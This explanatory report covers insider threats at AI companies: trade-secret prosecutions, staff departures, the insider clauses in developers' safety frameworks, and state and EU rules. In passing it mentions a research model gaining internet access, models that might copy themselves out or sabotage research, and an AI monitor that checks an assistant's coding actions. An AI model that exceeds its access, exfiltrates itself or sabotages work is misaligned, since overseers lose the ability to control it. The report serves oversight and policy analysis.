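The recent AI cases all involve alleged copying or improper access, perhaps because files leave evidence that memories don't. The case that has gone furthest is the prosecution of Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer. Ding copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents to a personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023, according to Information Age. In December 2023, two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded them to his own computer. The documents covered Google's AI chips and the hardware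 and software of the data centres where it trains large models.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. On 20 August the judge threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that he would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026)). The trade-secret convictions stood. Ding's lawyer had told the jury that he never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents (Bloomberg Law's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026)).

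On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) puts the fine at $2,500, but Business Today (2026) puts it at $25,000. Ding is appealing, and in October the State Department sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

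By comparison, Davis Lu received four years for sabotaging Eaton's systems. Ding's sentence is unlikely to deter someone who expects to make millions from a stolen design, although the trial and the loss of a career are also punishments. Ding began copying more than a year and a half before he resigned, so even a perfect exit procedure would have come too late.

xAI's claims have gone less well. In August 2025 it sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer, alleging that he took confidential information about its chatbot Grok after accepting a job at OpenAI (NDTV's *Elon Musk's xAI Sues Engineer For Allegedly Taking Secrets To OpenAI*). The following month a judge temporarily barred Li from working on generative AI at OpenAI. That order shows how much copied files matter in California. An employer there cannot keep someone from a rival by contract, but evidence of copying can persuade a court to restrict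 what the person does there.

xAI also sued OpenAI, accusing it of hiring staff in order to get xAI's secrets. Judge Rita Lin dismissed that suit in February 2026. She wrote that xAI had identified no misconduct by OpenAI and had instead pointed to eight employees who moved there at around the same time, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code (2)* (2026). xAI tried again, and Lin dismissed the new version permanently on 15 June. She found that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to reveal secrets or that its engineers knew he might have done so (Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026)). The ruling did not decide whether Li took anything, which is a question for the separate suit against him.

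Lin also ruled that asking a new hire to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). Such conversations are probably the main way remembered knowledge reaches a competitor. A company that sues over this knowledge needs evidence of what the new employer received and used, which the former employee's new colleagues have little reason to provide.

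Apple's suit against OpenAI, filed on 10 July 2026, concerns hardware rather than AI methods. *Apple Suing OpenAI, Two Former Employees for Trade Secrets Theft* (Gurman, 2026) reports Apple's allegation that OpenAI encouraged its employees to share information, components and drawings from unreleased products. The suit names Chang Liu, an electrical engineer who left Apple in January 2026, and Tang Tan, who spent 24 years at Apple and is now OpenAI's chief hardware officer. OpenAI told Information Age (2026) that it has "no interest in other companies' trade secrets".

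Apple also says a rare software bug let an engineer who had joined OpenAI keep access to confidential information on Apple's servers for weeks after leaving (Ars Technica's *Apple sues OpenAI after ex-engineer allegedly used bug to steal trade secrets* (2026)). If so, part of the case is about an ordinary failure to cut off access, which better offboarding can fix. Stanford law professor Mark Lemley said that hiring hundreds of Apple's employees is lawful in California, but that taking and using confidential documents would be a problem for OpenAI (Reuters' *Apple sues OpenAI, two former employees for trade secrets theft* (2026)).

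| Case | What a court has decided | What was still only alleged |
|---|---|---|
| Linwei Ding | He stole Google's trade secrets; prosecutors did not prove espionage. He is appealing. | – |
| xAI against Xuechen Li | A temporary limit on his work at OpenAI | That he took confidential information about Grok |
| xAI against OpenAI | Dismissed, with no chance to amend | – |
| Apple against OpenAI and two former employees | No ruling when Apple sued in July 2026 | That they took Apple's secrets and OpenAI encouraged it |

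None of these cases shows what happens when a researcher leaves with only what they remember. The anonymous allegation that Barret Zoph shared confidential information with competitors of Thinking Machines may describe such a case, but nobody has publicly said whether the alleged sharing involved files, conversations or neither.

### What the company left behind loses

If the head of infrastructure and six engineers walk out, the company's first problem is keeping the cluster running. Lawsuits over stolen knowledge are instead about what a rival gains. RAND's report on insights offers little help with keeping the cluster running because it is mostly about keeping insights secret.

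Large training runs fail often. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that during 54 days of training on about 16,000 processors, Meta's run stopped unexpectedly 419 times, or about once every three hours. Software handled nearly all of the interruptions, and engineers had to intervene significantly only three times. A cluster with equally good software might therefore keep running for a couple of weeks without the people who built it. After that, someone has to diagnose a fault that the software can't fix, and the people who wrote the software may be gone.

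Twitter provides some evidence that a service can survive losing most of its staff. After Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022, he cut its workforce from just under 8,000 to about 1,500 within six months. The site suffered several outages, including one in March 2023 that broke links and images, but it mostly kept working. An AI company could probably keep answering users' questions after a similar cut. Training the next model would be harder, because it requires people to make new decisions as well as maintain old systems.

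The evidence from open-source software is less encouraging. Avelino and colleagues studied 1,932 popular projects in *On the Abandonment and Survival of Open Source Projects* (2019). At some point, 16 percent had lost all the developers they depended on most, and only 41 percent of those projects survived by attracting replacements. An AI company can pay people to take over, which most open-source projects can't, but newcomers to the open-source projects could study the code and much of the discussion before joining because these were public.

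Security may deteriorate before anything visibly breaks. The people who left may be the only ones who know which alarms matter or why a firewall has an odd exception. Their replacements need broad permissions quickly and may loosen controls they don't understand in order to resume a training run.

Dividing knowledge into compartments limits what departing staff can take to a rival, but it can leave the company with nobody who understands their work. Suppose 30 engineers all understand a company's five main training techniques. If six leave, they can take all five techniques to a rival, but the remaining 24 still understand them. Now suppose the company divides the 30 into five groups of six, each knowing only one technique. If one group leaves, the rival learns only that technique, but nobody left at the company understands it.

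Written instructions reduce the damage, but they also give a thief something to copy. A better compromise is to have at least one person from another group learn each technique well enough to use it. RAND's fourth level includes mandatory holidays and job rotations for people with powerful access, mainly so that a substitute might notice misuse. The same practice would also show whether the substitute can do the job. A company could test this by asking a second team to restart a training run from a checkpoint while the usual team is unreachable.

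After an abrupt departure, the company may still need to ask former staff questions. It can pay them for a few weeks of advice by phone without reopening their accounts, or ask them to explain how to fix a fault while a current employee types the commands. They are more likely to agree if the company has treated them decently. If they have reason to want the company to fail, it needs to check their advice.

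### The case for letting people move

When staff leave, the company loses their knowledge, but science may gain. Researchers who change jobs combine methods that no single company had, and the threat of losing them gives employers a reason to pay and treat them well. According to the best-known argument of this kind, California's ban on non-competes helped Silicon Valley overtake the technology companies around Boston, where employers could restrict people's moves. The two regions differed in many other ways, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

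Better evidence comes from changes in the law. *Innovation and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements* (Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei, 2023) compared American states as they made noncompetes easier or harder to enforce, and found that a typical increase in enforceability led to 16 to 19 percent fewer patents over the following ten years. Patents are an imperfect measure for AI because companies keep many methods secret. Employers also reasonably argue that they will train people less if those people can leave at any time, and Starr (2019) found that workers receive somewhat more training in states that enforce noncompetes.

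The strongest safety argument for mobility is that it lets people refuse to work on something they think is dangerous without giving up their careers. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's research on controlling future AI systems, resigned in May 2024. He said publicly that safety had taken a back seat to products, and within two weeks he had joined Anthropic, whose founders had also left OpenAI. A one-year non-compete would have made him choose between staying at a company he no longer trusted and stopping work he thought was urgent.

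Researchers who move also spread safety techniques, but they can't easily leave the rest of their knowledge behind. Some techniques have both safety and commercial uses. Training models on people's ratings of their answers began partly as safety research, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite it as a method that would have given a rival a large commercial advantage had it leaked early. If a cautious company is ahead, each departure may also shorten the lead it could have used for testing. RAND takes no side on whether sharing general improvements is good for society and calls the question highly contested.

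Companies could publish methods for detecting dangerous behaviour, but let only small groups learn the methods that mainly make models more powerful. They could reserve long paid leave for the few people who know most of those methods. If the safety methods were published, departing safety researchers would also know what they may discuss. OpenAI and the three researchers it dismissed in 2026 could not agree on this.

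## What do companies promise and laws require?

Outsiders can't see how many people at an AI company can copy its weights, or how fast the company closes an engineer's accounts after a dismissal. They rely mostly on safety frameworks, in which developers describe how they will manage the worst risks from their models. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have each published one, and all five address theft of weights to some degree. Only Anthropic's defines which insiders it is meant to stop, and it leaves out those who matter most in a leadership dispute.

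### Five frameworks compared

Companies revise these documents often, so a promise made in 2025 may since have changed.

| Framework | Are insiders in scope? | Which ones? | Controls named | Sudden removal of staff or leaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, policy of July 2026 and risk report of February 2026 | Partly | Only people who cannot get access to systems that process weights | Second person's approval, egress limits, approved devices, hourly logins for privileged cloud accounts | Not mentioned |
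| OpenAI, April 2025 | Yes, in general terms | No distinction | Access limited to what a job needs; monitoring | Not mentioned |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Indirectly, through RAND's levels | Those RAND covers at SL3 and above, for models that speed up AI research | RAND's benchmarks | Not mentioned |
| Meta, February 2025 | Not as a separate group | – | Short access lists; protection against hacking and theft | Not mentioned |
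| xAI, August 2025 | Unclear | – | A general standard for information security | Not mentioned |

Delaney and colleagues quote OpenAI as writing that its safeguards "need to be robust to both malicious actors (either internal or external)" and misaligned models. That covers everyone from a contractor who can only query a model to an engineer who can copy it, but the statement includes no test for whether the safeguards are good enough.

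Google DeepMind links its security to RAND's scale, recommending roughly SL2 for models that could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. RAND's SL2 does not cover insiders, so this scheme does not call for protecting a model from the company's own staff just because it could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. DeepMind presents the levels as recommendations for the whole field.

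Meta's framework restricts access to a high-risk model to a core research team, and access to a model in its most serious category to a small number of experts. This reduces the number of insiders but does little to guard against those who still have access. xAI aimed to stop a "motivated non-state actor" from stealing its critical model information. An angry engineer would fit that description, but xAI did not make clear whether it meant to include employees.

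None of the five sets a deadline for closing a dismissed person's accounts or specifies who may order a lockout when the chief executive is a party to the dispute. These omissions are less alarming because companies usually keep offboarding rules in internal manuals. Anthropic, for example, holds a certificate under ISO 27001, an international security standard that expects companies to remove access when someone leaves. But auditors' findings are usually confidential, and checking how a company handles ordinary departures reveals little about how it would remove the person who runs the accounts.

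### Anthropic's change of May 2025

Anthropic calls its stricter set of protections AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. Its security measures are meant to make the company "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Anthropic first applied ASL-3 on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4.

Anthropic published non-binding plans for these protections in October 2024 and still lists the plans on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026). The plans included several levels of staff clearance, a programme to encourage employees to report insider risks, and fake model weights that would raise an alarm if anyone accessed them. Anthropic also planned to hire outside experts to simulate attacks by insiders.

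Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the protections the company had in place at the launch, including more than 100 new controls. To access weights, employees had to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. Their access then expired automatically. Company devices ran only approved software. Limits on outbound data were still preliminary. About 5.2 percent of employees worked on security or related tasks, just inside the company's target of 5 to 10 percent. Partners that ran the models had to have their own protections against insiders. Anthropic acknowledged that it still needed to reduce the exceptions to its controls and the ways around them.

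Eight days before the launch, Anthropic had changed a footnote in its policy. The security standard had covered employees in general and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new footnote also excluded every "sophisticated insider", defined as someone who has lasting access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. Everyone else was a "basic insider" and was still covered.

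The word "sophisticated" is misleading because the definition depends on access, not skill. A new researcher who can request an hour on the right machine is a sophisticated insider, but an expert hacker in the sales department without such access is not. At the imaginary company described earlier, the head of infrastructure and the researcher would both be out of scope. The chief executive would be a basic insider, unless the company's rules let chief executives request access.

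After the change, the people out of scope were still subject to the controls. A researcher who wanted access to model weights needed a colleague's approval, as before, but Anthropic no longer claimed that such controls were enough to stop that researcher.

Anthropic called the revision minor and gave two reasons in the policy's changelog. It applied ASL-3 mainly because people with basic scientific training might use a model to make chemical or biological weapons. That danger required many people to have an unfiltered model, which was more likely to result from someone bypassing the filters than from theft, and few employees could steal the weights anyway. The other danger, a model sabotaging the company's own research, does not require anyone to steal weights.

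Neither reason applies much to a leadership dispute, though both may be sound for the dangers they address. Someone who takes a model to a rival company harms its owner even if no terrorist ever uses it.

### Greenblatt's criticism

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, objected publicly the day after the launch. He pointed out that Anthropic had not explained what counted as a system that processes weights, or how many employees could get access to one. If access included any way of working with a model other than through a tightly restricted interface, he thought the exclusion might cover a large share of the technical staff. Anthropic's argument depended on few people being able to steal the weights, but the company published no figure.

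Greenblatt also doubted that a company could be well protected against organised criminals if it was not protected against its own engineers, because criminals commonly break in by taking over an employee's account. This is a good objection, but a criminal who steals an engineer's password still lacks the physical key and has to fool a colleague who may know the engineer's voice, while the real engineer has both the key and the colleague's trust. Controls that stop the criminal could therefore fail against the engineer, which is a reason to think Anthropic's two promises were at least consistent.

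His point about employees as judges of security is harder to answer. Staff who understand the systems can consider how they would steal the weights and complain if it looks easy. But once the company no longer aims to stop those staff from stealing the weights, an easy route isn't evidence that it has broken a promise.

Greenblatt suspected from the timing that Anthropic had not been able to meet the old standard. He allowed for innocent explanations, such as temporary measures that met the standard but cost too much to keep, or a late security review that found a problem. No public evidence shows which explanation is right. He also rejected the reasoning about research, because a stolen model that could do an entry-level researcher's work might help a less careful developer catch up. He did not think the immediate danger was great, credited Anthropic for publishing its changes, and considered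 most other companies' commitments worse.

In the launch announcement, Anthropic promised to keep improving its defences against "more sophisticated insider threats". It did not set a date.

### Do a cloud partner's staff count as insiders?

In November 2025 another critic accused Anthropic of breaking its policy, which still promised protection against corporate espionage teams. Anthropic's models ran in data centres owned by Amazon and Google, and the company had just announced that Microsoft would offer them too. All three firms also develop their own AI models. The critic argued that a senior executive at one of them could send a team to the machines, and that a skilled team with unlimited physical access could extract the weights. He estimated only about a 6 percent chance that any of the three would think this worth trying within a year, but his complaint was that Anthropic had promised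 to withstand such an attempt.

Whether Anthropic had broken its promise depended on whether a cloud company's staff count as insiders. If they do, the staff who can reach the machines are sophisticated insiders, and the May footnote excludes them. Otherwise, the policy covers them as a corporate espionage team.

Anthropic's replies did not settle the question. Its deputy chief information security officer wrote that ASL-3 protections applied everywhere the company's models ran, including in the cloud, and later pointed to the May change as the answer. A colleague involved with the policy also said at first that the scenario was out of scope, citing CISA's broad definition of an insider. He then explained that he had understood sophisticated insiders to be people with authorised access to the weights. He had asked around but still did not know why the policy was worded more broadly. On his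 reading, most data centre staff would not be sophisticated insiders, so the promise would include protection against them. His impression was that Anthropic was keeping that promise, but he said the judgement was not his to make.

The critic estimated that the broad reading covered 2,000 to 3,000 people, far more than the 50 to 100 that he and others he asked had expected. The Anthropic employee did not believe that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access. Neither side could point to a published count.

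They also disagreed about the technology. A commenter argued that Amazon designs its cloud so that none of its staff can read customers' data, and that an outside security firm had found no gaps in this claim. The critic replied that people with physical access to machines have often found ways in. The critic seems to be right on that narrow point, because vendors of confidential computing do not claim that their designs withstand physical attack. Such an attack might still fail or be detected.

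CISA defines insiders broadly so that organisations will watch more people. But Anthropic used the word for people it did not promise to stop, so a broader definition weakened its promise. A company that excludes a group from its promises should define that group as narrowly as it can and state how many people are in it.

### What Anthropic has promised since

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and published its first risk report under the new rules. The employee who had answered the critic had said he would argue for clearer wording in the next version, but the risk report repeats the old definition almost word for word. Anthropic explained in the report that sophisticated insiders were out of scope because stopping them "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". Nine months earlier, in May 2025, the company had argued that this protection was unnecessary.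 Both statements can be true, but the acknowledgment that Anthropic lacked the protection is more useful for judging the risk.

The report also lists ten controls, some of which would help after a dismissal. Users of privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour, so in the noon dismissal described earlier, a deputy who disabled the central login but forgot the deny policy would leave a cloud session open until about 1 p.m. instead of 11:59 p.m. Only company-managed devices can reach systems that hold weights, and sensitive systems reject requests from unapproved networks, even with a valid password. A working credential would therefore probably be useless to a former employee at home. Anthropic did not publish test results for these controls.

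The July version of Anthropic's rewritten *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the two differ greatly on insiders. For the industry, it recommends much stronger protection once AI can replace a company's entire research staff at a similar cost, or doubles the pace of AI progress. At that point, even insiders "with maximal levels of access" should not be much better able to cause a catastrophe. A company would need controls on all its employees and contractors, including the chief executive and the engineers with the most access. Of the five frameworks, only Anthropic's recommends controls on the chief executive.

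This is a recommendation, and Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to following it unilaterally. It argues that a careful company that stops to add protections may fall behind less careful ones, which would then set the pace. That argument is fairly strong against a commitment to pause model development, but much weaker against limits on a chief executive, who would lose almost no time by needing a second approval to obtain weights.

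In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi approved of the new policy's language on insiders and took it to mean that security must now protect against them. But the risk report published with the policy still excluded the insiders with the most access.

Anthropic lists its goals in a separate roadmap. By 1 January 2027 it wants "eyes on everything", meaning central records of all its critical development work. AI would search these records for worrying behaviour by people as well as models. In February 2026 an AI monitor checked at least 10 percent of the code edits and commands that Claude's coding tool made for more than 90 percent of employees. It raised about 10,000 alerts a week. Software filtered and summarised these, and a researcher read the summaries and about 20 full records. The monitor checked for misbehaviour by Claude, so it would not detect an engineer who copied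 files without Claude's help.

A complete record of everyone's work would also help whichever side controlled it in a leadership dispute, because that side could see which employees had been talking to a lawyer or a rival. The people who can search the record therefore need at least as much supervision as the people it covers.

Anthropic also aims to make a long list of security improvements by 1 July 2027. It thinks AI could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, which is when its recommendations on insiders would apply. It expects to have met most of its goals by then, but the deadline for this one is some months later. The goals are not firm commitments. In May 2026 the company moved the deadline for one security project from May to September so that staff could work on the broader improvements. At that time it doubted that isolated networks were feasible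 within a year or two, but by October it had built prototypes and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon.

In July 2026, Anthropic reduced ordinary employees' access to its complete risk reports. It used to share them with all staff who had regular clearance, but now it must share them with at least 200 people. Other staff get a lightly edited version. The company cited its growth and the need to compartmentalize information more. The change limits how many people can learn where its defences are weakest, but also how many can check whether the company is being honest in the public version.

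The policy makes the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer jointly responsible for the final decision on each risk report. It does not name anyone to act for them if the board suspends one or both. If the chief executive's removal were in dispute, staff might not know whether an approval was valid, just when they most needed a decision on whether a model was safe to keep running.

### OpenAI's tighter access and its halt system

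Much of what is known about OpenAI's handling of insiders comes from the press. The Information reported in 2025 that the company had dismissed some members of its insider-risk team, which worked to protect its secrets from people inside the company. The dismissals alone don't show whether OpenAI was cutting protection or reorganising it. Dismissing these staff abruptly could itself have created a risk, since they presumably knew what the company monitored.

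In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had tightened internal access after becoming more worried about foreign spying. Staff on some projects could discuss them only with colleagues admitted to the same project. OpenAI kept some of its technology on offline computers, required fingerprints to enter certain rooms, and blocked internet connections unless someone had approved them. These measures also limit what a departing employee can take.

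OpenAI described newer controls in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). It had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. According to OpenAI, frontier training now runs without live internet access, and the company reviews a model before moving it from research to staff use and again before release. The first review could limit how many employees can use the riskiest models.

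OpenAI also reported in that document that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. At 50 tokens a second, an agent could write another 1,750 tokens in that time, or two to three pages of text. Thirty-five seconds is short compared with the Akhter case, in which the first deletion came about six minutes after the dismissal. But the 35 seconds begin only after somebody has noticed the problem and given the order. One short command could also start a long file transfer, which might continue after the model's output stops.

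The halt system would be most useful against agents that a dismissed engineer had left running, but it would not stop an engineer from copying files by hand. It also creates a new risk, because anyone able to halt every job could stop a company's research in under a minute. In a leadership dispute, a sensible rule would let any of several people halt a job alone but require two people from different teams to prevent it from restarting.

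### California and New York: publish a plan and follow it

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the developer secures unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer "by internal or external parties". Some companies' voluntary frameworks do not explicitly cover insiders.

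Delaney and colleagues note that SB 53 requires companies to describe their practices and keep to them, but does not specify how good those practices have to be. Suppose one company writes that three people must approve every copy of its weights, and another writes that it trusts its engineers and asks them to sign confidentiality agreements. Both have described their practices, but if an engineer at each company then copies a model with one colleague's approval, only the first company has broken its plan. The law can therefore punish the first company and not the second, even though the first had the stricter rule.

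That gives lawyers a reason to keep frameworks vague, though public criticism gives companies a reason to make them more specific. A framework that doesn't cover insiders would arguably fail to meet the law's requirement, but one general sentence about them would probably be enough.

SB 53 also allows a developer to weaken its plan, but the developer must publish any significant change within 30 days and justify it. Anthropic published and justified its change when it excluded sophisticated insiders in May 2025, before the law existed. SB 53 would therefore not have prevented that change, though it would probably have made an unannounced one unlawful. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is a small sum for companies of this size.

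Anthropic handles SB 53 in compliance documents separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, so breaking a promise in the policy does not automatically break the law. The same may be true of other companies' voluntary frameworks. To learn what a developer is legally bound to do, one has to read the document it published to satisfy the statute.

The law also requires developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts someone in immediate danger of death or serious injury. But theft of weights counts as such an incident only if it results in death or injury. If a dismissed head of infrastructure took a model to a rival and nobody was hurt, the company would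 not have to report the theft under this rule.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators amended it after it passed, and according to Delaney and colleagues its text is now substantially identical to that of California's law. However, it gives companies only 72 hours to report, which is less time than California allows. It requires a plan but sets no minimum standard, so a developer can probably use much the same framework in both states.

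### The EU Code: named measures

European rules come closer to a minimum standard. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to protect the models adequately. Developers can show that they comply by following a Code of Practice, which was written with extensive input from AI companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only its safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

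Signatories of the code must define which attackers their security is meant to stop, and these must include insiders. Appendix 4.4 commits signatories to guard against insiders, including AI models, so it covers an employee or a model that copies a model out or sabotages the company's work. The measures include background checks on people who have or might reasonably gain access to unreleased weights, barriers that keep a model from copying itself out, and checks for tampering with training data.

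A signatory may use a different measure if it achieves the same goal. But a company that skipped background checks would have to explain to the European AI Office what it was doing instead, whereas in California it could leave the checks out of its plan. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies that break the Act's rules for these models up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

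Background checks would have helped in the Akhter brothers' case. Their employer dismissed them after discovering Sohaib's felony conviction, which a check before hiring should have revealed. Checks are much less useful against someone who joined with a clean record and fell out with the board five years later. Appendix 4.4 does not address that person's departure, but the code's other security measures limit who can access unreleased weights and require regular reviews of that access, which would reduce what the person could take.

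The code also treats theft as serious in itself. A first report is due within two to 15 days, depending on the harm, and within five days for a serious security breach such as the theft of weights. If the dismissed head of infrastructure took a model to a rival, the company would therefore have to report it in Europe, provided it had signed the code, but probably not in California.

| | Must insiders be covered? | Is there a minimum standard? | Must a company report stolen weights if nobody is hurt? |
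|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Yes, for unreleased weights | No | No |
| New York, RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Yes, in much the same terms | No | Probably not |
| EU Code of Practice, for signatories | Yes | Partly: named measures or equivalents | Yes, within five days if the breach is serious |

The EU AI Act does not specify whether it covers models that a developer uses only internally, according to Delaney and colleagues, though the code defines "use" to include use by the signatory itself. This gap matters for insider access because a company's newest and most valuable model is usually unreleased.

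### What regulators could count

The three sets of rules let companies decide most of what they report about insiders. Delaney and colleagues propose a common reporting format based on three questions from criminal investigation: whether an insider has the means, the motive, and the opportunity to cause a catastrophe with the company's models.

| | Evidence a company would report |
|---|---|
| Means | Whether internal models give more help with weapons or cyberattacks than public ones; whether they refuse harmful requests from authorised staff |
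| Motive | Checks before hiring for high-risk jobs; security violations, malicious or not; how many people the company flagged as a concern |
| Opportunity | How many employees and contractors are at each level of access; logging and approval rules; tests that simulate an insider working with a foreign intelligence service |

The counts by access level would cover the weights of retired models that are still highly capable, which companies may guard less carefully than those of their newest models. They would also show how many people Anthropic had put out of scope, which neither Greenblatt nor the later critic could determine.

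A single total of people with insider access would be misleading because it would combine those who could misuse a model with engineers who can reach its weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026 about 50,000 people used Claude on Anthropic's human feedback platforms without the filters meant to block help with biological weapons. Anthropic disclosed this in its August 2026 risk report and had not noticed the gap earlier, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Those people could misuse the model, but that access gave them no way to copy it.

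Delaney and colleagues want companies to send regulators the evidence on insiders in a confidential annex, but to publish more of what they report about misbehaving models. They argue that publishing details of vetting, monitoring and access rules would help a malicious insider evade them. For the same reason, companies rarely publish the results of tests in which experts try to break into their systems.

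This is a good argument for keeping methods secret, but a weaker one for keeping the counts secret. A thief gains little from learning that 40 people can copy a company's weights, while the public, investors and the company's own staff could notice if the number rose to 400. Companies could publish the count for each level in broad bands and give regulators the exact figures and the methods. Secrecy also prevents the kind of outside criticism that exposed the problems with Anthropic's definition, so more would depend on the regulator. Delaney and colleagues caution that reports are only as useful as a regulator's ability to assess them. A government office that holds every company's annex would also be an obvious target for spies.

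They suggest a report every three months, plus an update within 14 days if something undermines the company's argument that its internal use is safe. A sudden walkout could do that, since it might simultaneously give several people with high-level access a motive to misuse it. An update within 14 days would come far too late to help with a lockout, but soon enough for a regulator to ask who now has access.

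Their list has no entry for departures, and adding one would take little work. A company could report how many people with access to weights left during the quarter, how long it took to close their accounts, and how many working credentials it found afterwards. The longest time would matter more than the average. Suppose seven people left, and the company closed six sets of accounts in under ten minutes and the seventh after nine days. The median would be under ten minutes and would not show the nine-day delay, which the regulator would need to ask about.
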